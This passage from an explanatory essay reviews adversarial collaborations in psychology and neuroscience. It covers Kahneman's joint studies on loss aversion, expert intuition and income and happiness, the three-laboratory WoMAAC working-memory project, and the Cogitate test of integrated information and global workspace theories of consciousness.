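People usually demand more to give up something they own (their willingness to accept) than they would pay to acquire it (their willingness to pay). This gap is a problem for surveys that try to put a price on things like clean air, because the result depends on which amount people are asked to state. A common explanation is loss aversion, the idea that "losses loom larger than gains", as Kahneman and Tversky put it (quoted in Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*).

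Someone who sells a mug loses it, but it is less obvious whether a buyer feels the payment as a loss. The buyer might see it only as a forgone gain, since the same money could have bought something else.

The two possibilities imply different buying prices. Suppose a person would be equally happy to receive a free mug or a free $6, and that losses weigh twice as much as gains. This person would want $12 to sell a mug they owned. To buy one, they would pay up to $6 if the money counts as a gain forgone, but only $3 if it counts as a loss. The selling price would be twice the buying price in the first case and four times the buying price in the second.

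Kahneman, with Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, had run one experiment on this subject, and a group of British economists had run another. Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues (2003) explain in *Is there loss aversion in buying?* that the results seemed to conflict. Both experiments had contradicted the standard economic assumption that people's preferences do not depend on what they already have, but they supported slightly different alternatives to it. Kahneman thought that people do not normally feel the money they spend as a loss, and the British economists thought that they do.

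The joint experiment favoured the economists' hypothesis that people perceive money outlays as losses. Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues (2005) reported results "broadly consistent" with it in *Testing competing models of loss aversion*.

Kahneman kept his position. In *The Boundaries of Loss Aversion*, also from 2005, he and Nathan Novemsky proposed that money given up in purchases is not generally subject to loss aversion. This may have been reasonable, since a result that broadly agrees with a hypothesis in one experiment may not hold for other goods or other kinds of purchase, and a shopper with a budget may feel differently about spending than a participant in a laboratory. Still, an outsider who knew only the joint result should have become more confident in the British group's hypothesis.

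### When to trust an expert

Two of Kahneman's collaborations involved no new experiment. One began when two former friends published an aggressive comment on his work and turned down his offer of a joint study. One of them said that a controversy would be more interesting. Kahneman wrote a snide reply, but the day before it was due, he suggested replacing the exchange with a joint article that began with their points of agreement and then set out their conflicting views topic by topic. They accepted, and he thought the result was much better for everyone.

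Kahneman found his other collaboration, with Gary Klein, the most satisfying. Klein was a leader among applied psychologists who admired the intuition of experienced professionals and mostly rejected Kahneman's work on the failures of intuition. ShadowBox Training's *Conversations With Kahneman*, a first-person account of the collaboration, dates its start to 2004. Kahneman recalled that the paper took six or seven years, although it appeared about five years later, in 2009. People in both camps objected to the two men working together.

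Kahneman and Klein asked why expert intuition is sometimes marvellous and sometimes badly wrong. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concludes that reliable intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain cues worth learning, and enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. A fire commander who has attended hundreds of fires may meet these conditions, but someone who picks shares probably doesn't, however experienced, because the market has few stable cues. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is correct.

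Neither Kahneman nor Klein had to withdraw any findings. They had mostly studied different kinds of experts, and each had generalized from his own. Klein still admired experts, and Kahneman still distrusted them. Klein enjoyed funny stories about bureaucratic rules causing stupid mistakes, while Kahneman preferred ones about smug experts failing embarrassingly.

An agreement like this helps anyone decide whether to rely on an expert, but it is easier to reach than agreement on a disputed prediction. Neither man had said in advance what result would count against his view. People can still disagree about whether the conditions are met in a particular case, such as whether a psychiatrist gets good enough feedback to learn from.

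### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analyzed more than 450,000 survey responses and reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found instead that happiness keeps rising well beyond that point. He used about 1.7 million reports from some 33,000 employed adults, whom he had contacted through a phone app at random moments.

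Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed the app data together, with Mellers as the third author. Their paper, *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), shows that the relationship between income and happiness depends on how happy people are. Among roughly the least happy fifth, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then stopped rising. Among happier people it continued to rise, and in the happiest group it rose faster at high incomes.

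The disagreement came from Kahneman and Deaton's questions and Killingsworth's averaging. Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most people say yes when asked whether they felt happy, so these questions can pick out the unhappy but cannot distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy. Their measure of happiness was therefore in effect a measure of unhappiness. Killingsworth had let people answer on a continuous scale, but he averaged everyone's answers at each income. The levelling off among the unhappy and the acceleration among the happiest largely cancelled out, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain in average happiness.

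Killingsworth was right about the average, and Kahneman and Deaton had found a real pattern among unhappy people. The explanation is specific enough for others to check in any survey that uses a continuous scale.

The explanation of the income dispute is less secure than that of the goal-setting dispute. Latham and Erez varied the instructions and observed the effect, while Killingsworth and Kahneman looked for a pattern in data that one of them had already analysed. Unhappy people with high incomes are also a small part of the sample, so the levelling off of their happiness needs confirmation in new data. Neither original study changed anybody's income, so the reanalysis cannot show that a pay rise would make a given person happier.

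### Explained, narrowed or left open

The disputes about goal-setting and income both began with conflicting results from the rivals' own studies and ended when a difference in method explained the conflict. The difference, which neither theory was about, was the experimenter's manner in the goal-setting studies and the form of the answer in the income studies. Perhaps this explanation was easier to accept because neither side had to call the other's data bad.

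The rivals narrowed their disputes about regret and expert intuition to stated conditions. They agreed that some regrets over inaction are wistful and others painful, and that intuition is reliable in a regular environment with good feedback. The regret studies are less complete than the paper on intuition because they do not show which kind of regret a particular missed chance will produce.

The dispute about Linda stayed open in 2001, even though the experiments revealed a new effect of the fillers that everyone accepted. The question of whether spending feels like a loss also stayed open, but less clearly. The joint result favoured one side, but Kahneman's continued disagreement left the question unsettled.

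Kahneman called the results of his three experimental collaborations "messy and incoherent", with wrong predictions on both sides each time. The Linda experiments fit this description closely, since each man was wrong about the "and are" wording in at least one experiment and both were wrong about the "who are" wording in the first. The regret studies fit it only loosely. Both sides had overgeneralised, but the result was coherent enough for the three authors to describe it in two sentences.

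The remark fits the spending experiment least well. That experiment's published conclusion supports one hypothesis over the other, so only one side was wrong on the main question. The word "broadly" suggests some details did not fit, and Kahneman may have been thinking of those. The goal-setting experiments, which were not his, also produced a fairly clean answer, so tests designed by rivals don't always produce messy results.

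A more modest version of his claim holds. Kahneman was wrong about something in each of the three collaborations: the pain of old regrets, the effect of "and are" on its own, and how people feel about money they spend.

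## What changed when three memory laboratories worked together for years?

Most early adversarial collaborations ended after a single paper. The three laboratories studied working memory together for four years and ran fifteen main experiments, so their theories had more time to change. They called the project WoMAAC, for "Working Memory across the Adult Lifespan: an Adversarial Collaboration".

The collaboration began with a 2014 conference poster from Robert Logie's group at Edinburgh. The group had asked people to remember a string of digits for a few seconds while judging positions on a screen. The judging did not harm their memory for the digits, but Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos, who work in Switzerland, had a theory that predicted it would. They talked to Logie during a break in the programme, and the three decided to run experiments together instead of continuing to contradict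 each other in print. They then invited Nelson Cowan of the University of Missouri, whose theory did not fit the results either. Logie (2023), in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, recalls that the teams spent their first six months agreeing on a basic experiment and on how to work together. The UK's Economic and Social Research Council paid for the project from May 2016.

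### Three theories of a small capacity

People use working memory to keep a running total while adding up a bill. The theorists all accepted that it holds very little, but they disagreed about why.

Logie favours the multicomponent theory, which divides working memory into specialised parts. One stores the sounds of words, another stores visual material, and others are used for thinking. A person should therefore be able to remember letters while doing arithmetic, as long as neither task overloads the part that handles it.

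Barrouillet and Camos, who developed the theory of time-based resource sharing, hold that memories fade within seconds unless a person refreshes them by turning attention back to them. In their account, people can attend to only one thing at a time, so someone remembering letters while doing sums has to switch between refreshing the letters and working out the sums. The larger the share of time the sums take up, the more the letters fade.

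In Cowan's embedded-processes theory, working memory is the currently active part of long-term memory, together with a focus of attention that holds about three or four items. Doing sums takes up some of that focus and pushes letters out.

### Letters, then sums, then letters

In the project's central task, participants saw a random series of letters, one per second. For the next ten seconds, they pressed one of two buttons to mark sums such as 3 + 5 = 8 as correct or incorrect. Then they typed the letters in order. In other blocks, they did only the memory task or only the arithmetic.

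To match the difficulty to each person, the researchers first gave participants five letters. Those who got at least 80% right over two trials received one more letter, and the others received one fewer. The researchers set the number of sums the same way. In the first experiment, the average participant could manage about six letters, or eight sums in ten seconds.

The quantity in dispute was the dual-task cost:

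dual-task cost = accuracy on a task alone − accuracy on that task when doing both

The camps also needed a common meaning for "small". Multicomponent theorists had previously described a drop of about 10% as small, and pointed to how much people still remembered. Their rivals pointed to the drop. Doherty, Belletier and colleagues (2018), in *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory*, therefore asked every camp to predict costs on one scale, which compares the change in performance with the ordinary differences between people:

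effect size = change between conditions ÷ standard deviation between participants

On this scale 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Logie's camp predicted a small drop in memory performance and none in arithmetic. Barrouillet and Camos predicted medium drops in both, and Cowan's camp predicted large drops in both.

With 64 participants, the drop in memory was 0.73, or roughly ten percentage points of accuracy. Arithmetic did not get measurably worse. A Bayes factor of more than 6,000 favoured a statistical model with no effect on arithmetic over the next best model. Another 64 people heard the letters and recalled them aloud. Logie's camp had expected no drop in memory here, because spoken letters should go straight into the store for sounds, but the drop grew to 1.21. Arithmetic got slightly worse this time, by 0.43.

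Logie's camp had therefore made the most accurate prediction for arithmetic but underestimated the drop in memory performance. The other two camps had expected memory to decline but overestimated the decline in arithmetic. The laboratories' loyalties do not seem to explain the result, since Edinburgh, the home of the multicomponent theory, found slightly larger drops in memory performance than the Swiss laboratories did.

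### Taking away silent speech

The multicomponent camp suggested that people had silently repeated the letters while the researchers measured how many they could remember. This would have inflated the measurement and made the lists too long for the store itself. If so, measuring people's memory while preventing silent repetition should give shorter lists that fit the store, and the drop in performance should shrink or vanish.

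Doherty and colleagues tested this in two more experiments with 32 participants each. Participants said "ba" twice a second, both while the researchers set the level of difficulty and during the task itself, which makes silent rehearsal very difficult. The lists shortened to about five letters. The drop in memory performance was larger than in the corresponding earlier experiments, at 1.64 when people saw the letters and 1.32 when they heard them.

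Cowan's camp had predicted the increase. If sums push a fixed number of letters out of attention, the proportional loss is greater when the list is shorter. One letter is 17% of a list of six and 20% of a list of five. The paper's discussion also credits time-based resource sharing with predicting the increase, but before the third experiment, Barrouillet and Camos had predicted only a medium loss, as they had for the first two.

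This was the project's clearest test of an explanation that a camp had offered after a failed prediction, and the explanation failed. The multicomponent camp then suggested that people who cannot rehearse use memory tricks, such as finding meaning in the letters, and that these tricks draw on the same long-term knowledge as arithmetic.

### Older participants and paid priorities

Rhodes, Jaroslawska and colleagues (2019), in *Storage and processing in working memory*, gave the task to 164 people aged 18 to 81 in Edinburgh and Missouri. They also paid participants to favour either the letters or the sums. Each trial was worth 100 points, which the researchers split between the two in ratios from 90:10 to 10:90. Participants could exchange their points for a few pounds or dollars.

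The payments help show whether the tasks compete. If the letter task and the sums draw on the same limited attention, people can shift some of it to the task that pays better, and they will do worse on the other. If the tasks use separate parts of the mind, people have no shared attention to shift. A drop in performance that remains however the points are divided is less informative, because it could have several causes.

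Memory showed both effects. Adding the sums reduced memory by 1.35 even when the letters were worth 90 of the 100 points, and memory worsened by about another 0.65 as the points for letters fell from 90 to 10. Arithmetic worsened by about 0.95 when its own points fell by the same amount, but adding the letters did not clearly worsen it.

The basic drop in memory performance grew by 0.42 for every 19 years of age. The effect of the payments stayed about the same across ages, so older participants were as able as younger ones to favour the task that paid more. The table gives the main predictions from the first experiment and from the study of ageing.

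| Question | Multicomponent | Time-based resource sharing | Embedded processes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do sums harm memory in young adults? | A little | Moderately | A lot | Yes, by 0.73 |
| Does remembering letters harm arithmetic in young adults? | No | Moderately | A lot | No measurable harm |
| Does the basic cost to memory grow with age? | No, or slightly | No | Yes | Yes, by 0.42 per 19 years |
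| Can people trade one task against the other? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does this trade-off change with age? | No | No | Perhaps it shrinks | No measurable change |

Some correct predictions deserve less credit than others. The multicomponent camp correctly predicted that age would not alter the trade-off, but only because it had expected no trade-off at all. Cowan and colleagues nevertheless list the result as consistent with that theory. Cowan's camp was wrong about the same question, but it had devised its prediction for this study and did not regard it as central.

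Earlier evidence was mixed on whether doing two tasks at once lowers performance more in older people. Several smaller studies that adjusted the difficulty for each person found no increase with age, but experiments from 1984, in which people remembered letters and digits together, did find one. Rhodes and colleagues suggest that, with a larger sample, they may have detected what the smaller studies missed. They also point out that their sums appeared at a fixed pace. When people can set their own pace, older people may protect their memory by slowing down on the other task.

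### Abandoned, modified or closer to a rival

A theorist can abandon a theory, or keep its central claim and modify the rest. A theorist can also come to predict the same results as a rival without accepting the rival's explanation. For example, both Cowan's camp and its rivals, Barrouillet and Camos, could now predict the larger drop in recall with shorter lists, but they still disagreed about what caused it. Cowan's camp said that sums push letters out of attention, whereas Barrouillet and Camos said that the letters fade because the person isn't refreshing them.

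Nobody abandoned a theory. Logie reports that none of the fifteen experiments produced results that fully matched any camp's predictions, and each camp could usually explain afterwards why a result still fitted its assumptions. Cowan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the differences between the theories "remain rather entrenched". But they thought the details were shifting, because each camp now had to explain results it might have preferred to ignore. They called these changes minor and said the camps' predictions had become more alike as a result.

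Having three theories instead of two also made it harder for the camps to become fixed opponents. Cowan's predictions for young adults were closest to those of Barrouillet and Camos, but Barrouillet and Camos were closer to Logie on ageing.

The researchers were less certain about convergence than the conclusions of their 2020 article suggest. Near the end of the article, they say they hope to reach a point where their views "will at least begin to shift toward one another", so convergence was still partly something they expected to happen.

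The camps differed in how much of their theories they gave up. Barrouillet and Camos proposed that people attend to the sums first because each one needs an immediate answer. They kept the idea of shared attention but now had to explain what makes attention switch, which their theory did not specify. Cowan's camp proposed that people look up the answers to simple sums in long-term memory and can't interrupt the process once it has begun. That explains why arithmetic did not suffer, and it leads to the new prediction that people should do worse on a task that does not rely on such knowledge when they also have letters to remember.

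The multicomponent theory had to change most. Its advocates could say that measured memory span reflects several parts of the mind, some of which people also use for arithmetic. Rhodes and colleagues, who include Logie, considered this sensible but warned that unless the theory specifies which parts are used when, it is "functionally equivalent" to one in which memory and arithmetic tasks share a resource. They still disagreed about whether to call that resource attention.

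### What the later papers did with the changes

By 2023 Logie could cite changes in the other published theories that brought them closer to his own. Cowan had acknowledged that people may store a small amount of specialised information, such as sounds, outside the focus of attention. Barrouillet and Camos had added separate temporary stores for sounds, for visual and spatial material, and for movements.

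It is harder to say how much the collaboration contributed to this, because there is no comparison group of theorists who did not take part. Logie notes earlier signs that the camps were not so far apart. In 2009 Camos and Barrouillet had already distinguished silent rehearsal from refreshing by attention, and in 2014 Cowan had separated a central part of working memory from more specialised storage. The joint work may have sped up changes that were already under way.

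Logie proposed that the remaining differences are largely about the level of explanation. He compared them to the difference between timing a sprinter over 100 metres and studying how the heart, lungs and muscles produce that time. In his view, Cowan describes the overall capacity of working memory, and the multicomponent theory describes the parts that produce it. This may be true of their broader aims, but it doesn't explain why the camps made different predictions about the same scores in the experiments. Logie's combined theory also remains a multicomponent one, in which control comes from the interaction of many parts rather than from a central executive.

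Advocates of the multicomponent theory other than Logie also describe the field in terms that favour it. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (2024), a review by some of them, suggests that most other theories share its core features and differ mainly in detail and emphasis. The review still describes Cowan's theory as having no separate short-term stores for different kinds of material, despite the concession Logie reports.

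Later experiments did test some of the modifications. Cowan's camp had revised its theory halfway through the first series, after seeing that arithmetic hardly suffered. It now assumed that people prioritize the sums, and predicted that arithmetic would not suffer in the last two experiments. The prediction was right when people saw the letters, but when they heard them, arithmetic suffered by 0.42. The camp had said beforehand that such a result would require further changes to the theory.

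Logie describes a later study in which the same group asked people how they had done the sums. Some had counted up to the answer, and others had remembered it. When they also had letters to hold in mind, fewer reported counting and more reported remembering. This helps explain why their accuracy held up, and it partly supports Cowan's idea about looking up answers. But it also shows that people can change how they do the sums, which the researchers had not allowed for in their original predictions.

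The same reports offer some support for the multicomponent camp's explanation of the drop in memory performance. People said they used memory tricks more often when they had to repeat "ba" and less often when they had to do sums as well, as one would expect if the tricks and the sums compete. But people can misreport their own thinking, and a theory that lets them choose among many strategies needs to predict which they will choose.

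Jaroslawska, Rhodes and colleagues (2020), in *What affects the magnitude of age-related dual-task costs in working memory?*, investigated why doing two tasks at once lowers older people's performance more than younger people's. They gave 119 younger and older adults four versions of the second task, to test whether this difference depends on how much the two tasks overlap and on access to stored meanings. The question came from the explanations the camps had offered in 2019.

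It has become less certain that dual-task costs grow with age. Logie cites a meta-analysis from the project that found little or no extra cost in older people when researchers had adjusted the difficulty for each person, as Rhodes and colleagues had done. More recently, Forsberg, Belletier and colleagues (2025), in *Different measures of working memory decline at different rates across adult ageing*, reported that dual-task costs level off in mid-life, whereas Rhodes and colleagues had found a steady rise up to the age of 81. Theorists who changed their accounts to fit that rise may have to revise them.

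## What did the test of two theories of consciousness find?

Cogitate, a much larger project than the memory study, compared two of the most widely discussed theories of consciousness, integrated information theory (IIT) and global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). The theorists helped write the test, but other people ran it. In the memory study, the three laboratories each had a theory to defend and ran the experiments themselves. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in Nature on 30 April 2025, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported that each theory had failed at least one important prediction that its advocates had endorsed.

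### Broadcasting and integration

Both theories are attempts to explain why some brain activity comes with an experience, such as seeing a face or feeling pain, while other activity goes unnoticed. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) summarises the theories and sets out the plan for testing them. Its authors include the leading advocates of both theories.

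According to GNWT, many specialised circuits process information at the same time without our being aware of it. Information becomes conscious when the activity carrying it grows strong enough to set off the workspace, a network of cells with long-range connections. The workspace amplifies the information and broadcasts it, so that many other brain systems can use it. GNWT's advocates call the workspace's sudden activation "ignition" and expect it about a quarter of a second after an image appears. The workspace extends over several parts of the brain, but the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to it. Stanislas Dehaene represented GNWT in the project.

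IIT starts from five properties that its advocates believe every experience has. One is unity, meaning that a person has a single experience of a scene, not several independent experiences of its parts. The advocates conclude that for a physical system to have these properties, its parts must affect one another so closely that dividing the system would destroy something. A quantity called phi measures how much would be lost, and IIT assigns consciousness to whichever set of brain cells has the highest phi. IIT requires no broadcast. Giulio Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly, who represented the theory, expect phi to be highest towards the back of the cortex, where cells have dense, grid-like connections.

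### Why the project tested brain regions

Nobody can measure phi in a human brain. Calculating it would require knowing how the brain would respond to every possible disturbance of its state. Twenty cells that can each be on or off have more than a million possible states, and the cortex has billions of cells. GNWT's core claim, that broadcasting information makes it conscious, is also hard to test directly because it is about what the brain computes. It could be true even if the theory's advocates were wrong about which regions do the broadcasting.

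The two theories disagree about anatomy in ways that existing instruments can test. Ferrante and colleagues therefore compared the prefrontal cortex with the posterior cortex, at the back of the brain. They left out the parts of GNWT's workspace that lie further back, where the theories' predictions differ less.

This made the experiment possible but limited what it could refute. Melloni and colleagues call IIT's claim about the back of the brain an "auxiliary prediction", so if it failed, IIT's advocates could revise the anatomical claim and keep the mathematics. GNWT's advocates could do something similar.

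### Theorists outside the laboratory

Researchers met in Seattle in early 2018 to look for predictions on which the theories disagreed. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, who led the project, spent the following months working out the experiments with the theorists. The theorists approved the predictions, the results that would count as passing or failing, and the interpretation of each outcome. They also advised on which parts of the brain to analyse. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025), everyone agreed beforehand to accept the outcome.

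Seven laboratories in the United States, Europe and China then collected the data. At least two laboratories used each kind of instrument, so that no result would depend on a single team or machine. Ferrante and colleagues say they kept the theorists away from data collection and analysis to reduce bias.

The separation was not complete. ARC-COGITATE (2025), the consortium's web page about the paper, lists Boly both as an advocate of IIT and as the leader of the Wisconsin site, one of three that recorded from electrodes in patients' brains. She also advised on methods, as did Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos, who contributed to the adversaries' discussion of the draft. Other people made the Wisconsin recordings, and researchers in New York and Frankfurt carried out the main analyses of the electrode data. The project was mostly but not entirely neutral, and the arrangement still protected the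 results much better than letting each camp test itself.

To keep their analysis choices from biasing the results, the researchers also used one third of the scanning data to tune the analysis, added the chosen methods to the preregistration, and ran them on the remaining two thirds. They had originally planned to split the data in half. They did not split the electrode recordings, because such data are rare and the pandemic had made them harder to collect. Several of the most important results come from these recordings and therefore lack this safeguard.

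### Images nobody could miss

The project enrolled 256 participants and used three methods, with different people for each:

- 120 people had functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. It locates activity to within a few millimetres but can't follow rapid changes.
- 102 people had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. Its timing is accurate to about a millisecond, but activity in one region can leak into the estimate for another.
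- 34 people with epilepsy already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Electrodes give precise timing and location, but only where doctors have placed them. The researchers had hoped for 50 patients.

After exclusions and the one-third split, the final tests used 73 people with fMRI, 65 with MEG and about 30 with electrodes.

Participants watched a series of images in the centre of a screen. Each image showed a face, an object, a letter or a "false font", an invented symbol that looks like a letter. Each category had 20 items, shown from the front, the left or the right for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (Liu, Ferrante and colleagues, 2026) describes the MEG version, in which each person saw 1,440 images.

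At the start of each block, participants learned two targets and pressed a button whenever one appeared. In some blocks the targets were a particular face and a particular object, so participants had to check every face and object but could ignore the letters and false fonts. In other blocks the targets were a letter and a false font, and participants could ignore the faces and objects. They never needed to pay attention to an item's orientation.

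This design helps separate brain activity involved in seeing from activity involved in doing the task. The prefrontal cortex might respond to a face only because the person is deciding whether to press a button. If its activity also differs between faces and objects when neither matters for the task, that explanation is less likely.

Most experiments on consciousness compare images that people notice with images they miss. In this one, every image was large, clear and central, so that an advocate of either theory could not blame a failed prediction on a weak signal. The plan also included an experiment in which people play a video game and overlook some of the background images.

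The design depends on the auxiliary assumption that people experienced each image for as long as it was on the screen. Eye-tracking showed that they kept looking at the centre. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people had been conscious of the images, including the ones they could ignore. But remembering an image does not show how long the experience of it lasted. Dehaene raised this problem in his reply.

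### Can researchers read the image from the front of the brain?

The first prediction concerned where the brain holds information about what a person sees. The researchers trained a computer program called a decoder to identify the kind of image on the screen from brain activity, then tested it on activity not used in training. To decode category, they trained it on responses to images that mattered for the task and tested it on responses to images that did not, and vice versa.

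GNWT's advocates expected the decoder to work on activity from the prefrontal cortex. IIT's advocates expected it to work best on activity from the back of the brain, and expected that adding prefrontal activity would not improve its accuracy. A theory passed only if decoding succeeded in the region it predicted for both category (with at least one pair, such as faces and objects) and orientation (with at least one category).

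The project treated this prediction as critical for GNWT but not for IIT. According to IIT, consciousness depends on how a network affects itself, not on what an outside observer can read from it. The distinction is reasonable because a decoder can find information that the brain never uses. It also means that a failed prediction would count less against IIT than against GNWT.

The table shows the decoder's approximate accuracy. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time for category and 33% for orientation.

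| What the decoder guessed | Region | fMRI | MEG | Electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object | Posterior | 75% | Above chance | Over 95% |
| Face or object | Prefrontal | 60% | Above chance | 70% |
| Direction of a face | Posterior | 45% | 75% | 95% |
| Direction of a face | Prefrontal | Not detected | 35% | Not detected |

Researchers could decode an image's category from both prefrontal and posterior activity, even across tasks. This supports GNWT against the view that the prefrontal cortex responds only to the demands of a task. In the electrode recordings, the prefrontal information lasted only about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, while the posterior information lasted roughly as long as the image.

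The results for face orientation distinguished the two theories. Researchers could decode which way a face was pointing from posterior activity, but not from prefrontal activity measured with fMRI or electrodes. Decoding from prefrontal MEG data was 35% accurate, barely above chance, and the signal may have leaked from the back of the brain.

Ferrante and colleagues calculated Bayes factors of 5.11 to 8.65 in favour of the prefrontal electrodes carrying no information about face orientation. Someone who had thought it equally likely that the electrodes did or didn't carry this information should now be 84% to 90% confident that they didn't.

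That confidence depends on the hypothesis that "no information" was compared with. Under that hypothesis, every level of accuracy was equally likely, including very high ones. A hypothesis that predicted accuracy just above chance would have done better against "no information". The fMRI evidence was also incomplete. Between 34% and 55% of the small volumes measured in the prefrontal cortex gave substantial evidence against orientation information, 1% to 9% gave evidence for it, and the rest were inconclusive.

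Adding prefrontal activity to posterior activity did not improve the decoder's accuracy. For faces and objects, the Bayes factor against an improvement was about 19,400 with electrodes and 3 with MEG. This fits IIT, but GNWT's advocates also expect it, because in their theory the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information without adding to it. The decoder was already over 95% accurate with the posterior electrodes alone, which left little room for improvement.

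IIT therefore passed. GNWT passed on category, but its overall result depends on how strictly one applies the criterion. Ferrante and colleagues say that a theory had to pass on both category and orientation, though in their discussion they describe a lenient approach in which passing on either was enough to avoid failure. Under the stricter rule, GNWT failed with fMRI and electrodes and narrowly passed with MEG. Participants could see which way a face was pointing, but the researchers found little sign of this in the prefrontal cortex, which should broadcast what people see according to GNWT. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that the region may broadcast only part of an experience, such as abstract categories.

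### What happens while an image stays on the screen?

A person who looks at a picture for a second and a half experiences it the whole time. According to IIT, the experience is identical to the state of a network, so the network should stay active for as long as the experience lasts. In GNWT, the workspace needs to act only when something changes. It ignites when the image appears, goes quiet while the brain stores the content silently, and ignites again when the image disappears and the person sees a blank screen.

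The theories therefore predict different patterns of brain activity when an image is shown for one second. Between 0.8 and 1.0 seconds after it appears, IIT predicts activity at the back of the brain, and GNWT predicts little activity in the prefrontal cortex. Between 1.3 and 1.5 seconds, when the image has gone, IIT predicts that the activity at the back of the brain will have stopped, and GNWT predicts a new burst of prefrontal activity.

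IIT would fail unless activity in the posterior cortex carried information about the image for as long as the image was shown. GNWT would fail unless the prefrontal cortex showed a burst of activity at both the start and the end of the image. Each pattern had to appear for at least one feature of the image: category, identity or orientation.

Activity at 25 of the 657 posterior electrodes tracked how long the image was shown. Twelve of these electrodes, mostly in areas that handle early vision, tracked it for every category of image, and the other 13 only for particular categories, mostly faces. The patterns of activity across all the posterior electrodes also differed between faces and objects for as long as the longest images were shown.

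IIT passed, but few electrodes showed the sustained activity it predicts. The 25 that did were less than 4% of the posterior total and about 13% of the 194 that responded to the images at all. Among the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only eight stayed active as IIT predicts, and most of the others responded briefly when the face appeared. IIT could still pass because the criterion required only that sustained activity be present.

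Orientation was a problem for IIT here too. Information about the direction a face was pointing was weak at the back of the brain and disappeared after half a second, although the face could stay in view for another second. Information about which object, letter or false font a person was seeing lasted, but information about which face they were seeing did not. The MEG data didn't match either theory's predictions, so IIT's pass depends on the electrode data, and the researchers had not held back any of that data for a final test.

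GNWT did worse. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, and 24 of those responded selectively to a particular category. GNWT predicted a burst at the start and another at the end, but no electrode showed both. For all 655, a simpler pattern explained the data better than GNWT's, with a Bayes factor above 3.

Ferrante and colleagues checked whether they had missed the second burst. Their method found the start-and-end pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect the pattern where it existed. They also allowed for an earlier burst, selected the most informative electrodes, and ran a separate analysis timed to the image's disappearance. An exploratory search with no fixed timing found a single prefrontal electrode with bursts about 0.15 seconds after the image appeared and again about 0.15 seconds after it disappeared, both earlier than predicted.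 One analysis of MEG data showed the pattern in a region near the front of the brain, but the result depended on the analysis settings, and signal leaking from the back of the brain could explain it.

The missing burst is the strongest result against GNWT. What the participants saw changed when the image gave way to a blank screen, so the workspace should have registered the change. Poor sensitivity is an unlikely explanation, because the same electrodes had responded clearly at the start of the same images.

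GNWT's advocates had hedged their prediction in the published plan. Melloni and colleagues wrote that ignition would "possibly also" occur at the end of an image, and only if the person consciously noticed that it had ended. The criterion for passing did not include that condition. If the project had measured when people noticed the end of each image, the result would have been harder to explain away.

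### Do distant regions synchronise?

The last prediction was about communication between brain regions. The activity of groups of brain cells rises and falls in rhythms, and many researchers take matching rhythms in two regions as a sign that the regions are interacting. Both theories predict this synchrony during conscious vision, but between different regions and for different lengths of time.

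IIT predicts that areas specialised for faces or objects will synchronise with early visual cortex, which handles simple features such as edges. This synchrony should be in a fast rhythm called gamma and last as long as the image. GNWT predicts that the specialised areas will synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the image appears. Each theory would fail if its own pattern was absent.

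The preregistered measure, pairwise phase consistency, compares the timing of the two rhythms across trials. On each trial, one rhythm is ahead of the other by some gap, measured as an angle. The measure asks how similar the gaps are:

consistency = average of cos(gap on one trial − gap on another trial), over all pairs of trials

If the gap is the same on every trial, every difference is zero and the result is 1. If the gaps are random, the positive and negative values cancel and the result is close to 0.

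Neither theory passed. The electrodes showed some synchrony between the specialised areas and early visual cortex, but only in slow rhythms, and it ended within about 0.75 seconds. Most of it came from both areas responding to the same image. The electrodes showed no selective synchrony between the specialised areas and the prefrontal cortex in the period GNWT predicted. MEG showed brief, slow synchrony with both regions, but this also mostly reflected the immediate response to the image.

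Ferrante and colleagues regard the missing sustained synchrony as the most direct challenge to IIT, because the theory says that a network's connections, as well as its activity, determine what a person experiences. However, the evidence is weaker than that against GNWT's second burst. Only 12 electrodes were in early visual cortex, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The electrode data gave Bayes factors of 1.15 to 4.9 against IIT's prediction, and a factor of 1.15 is almost no evidence. The prediction's failure is more credible because MEG gave factors above 3 and did not depend on where doctors had put electrodes.

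The researchers also departed from their plan to include only electrodes with sustained activity. They had too few of these, so they relaxed the rule. The stricter rule gave similar results, but IIT's advocates later objected to the change.

### A second measure of connectivity

The researchers then tried another measure, dynamic functional connectivity. According to the paper's supplement (2025), they added it because they had found no connectivity using the preregistered measure, which is easily disrupted by noise. The new measure tracks whether the strength of activity in two regions rises and falls together, even if the rhythms are not aligned.

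This measure gave GNWT considerably more support. In the electrode data, the researchers found gamma-rhythm connections between the prefrontal cortex and both face-selective and object-selective areas within the predicted period. They had already removed the immediate response to the image, so it could not explain the connections. For faces, they analyzed the two kinds of task separately and found the connection in both.

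IIT gained much less support. Object-selective areas were connected with early visual cortex, but only briefly. There was little sign of a connection for face-selective areas, although the evidence against one was weak (a Bayes factor of just 1.3). These comparisons used recordings from only four patients.

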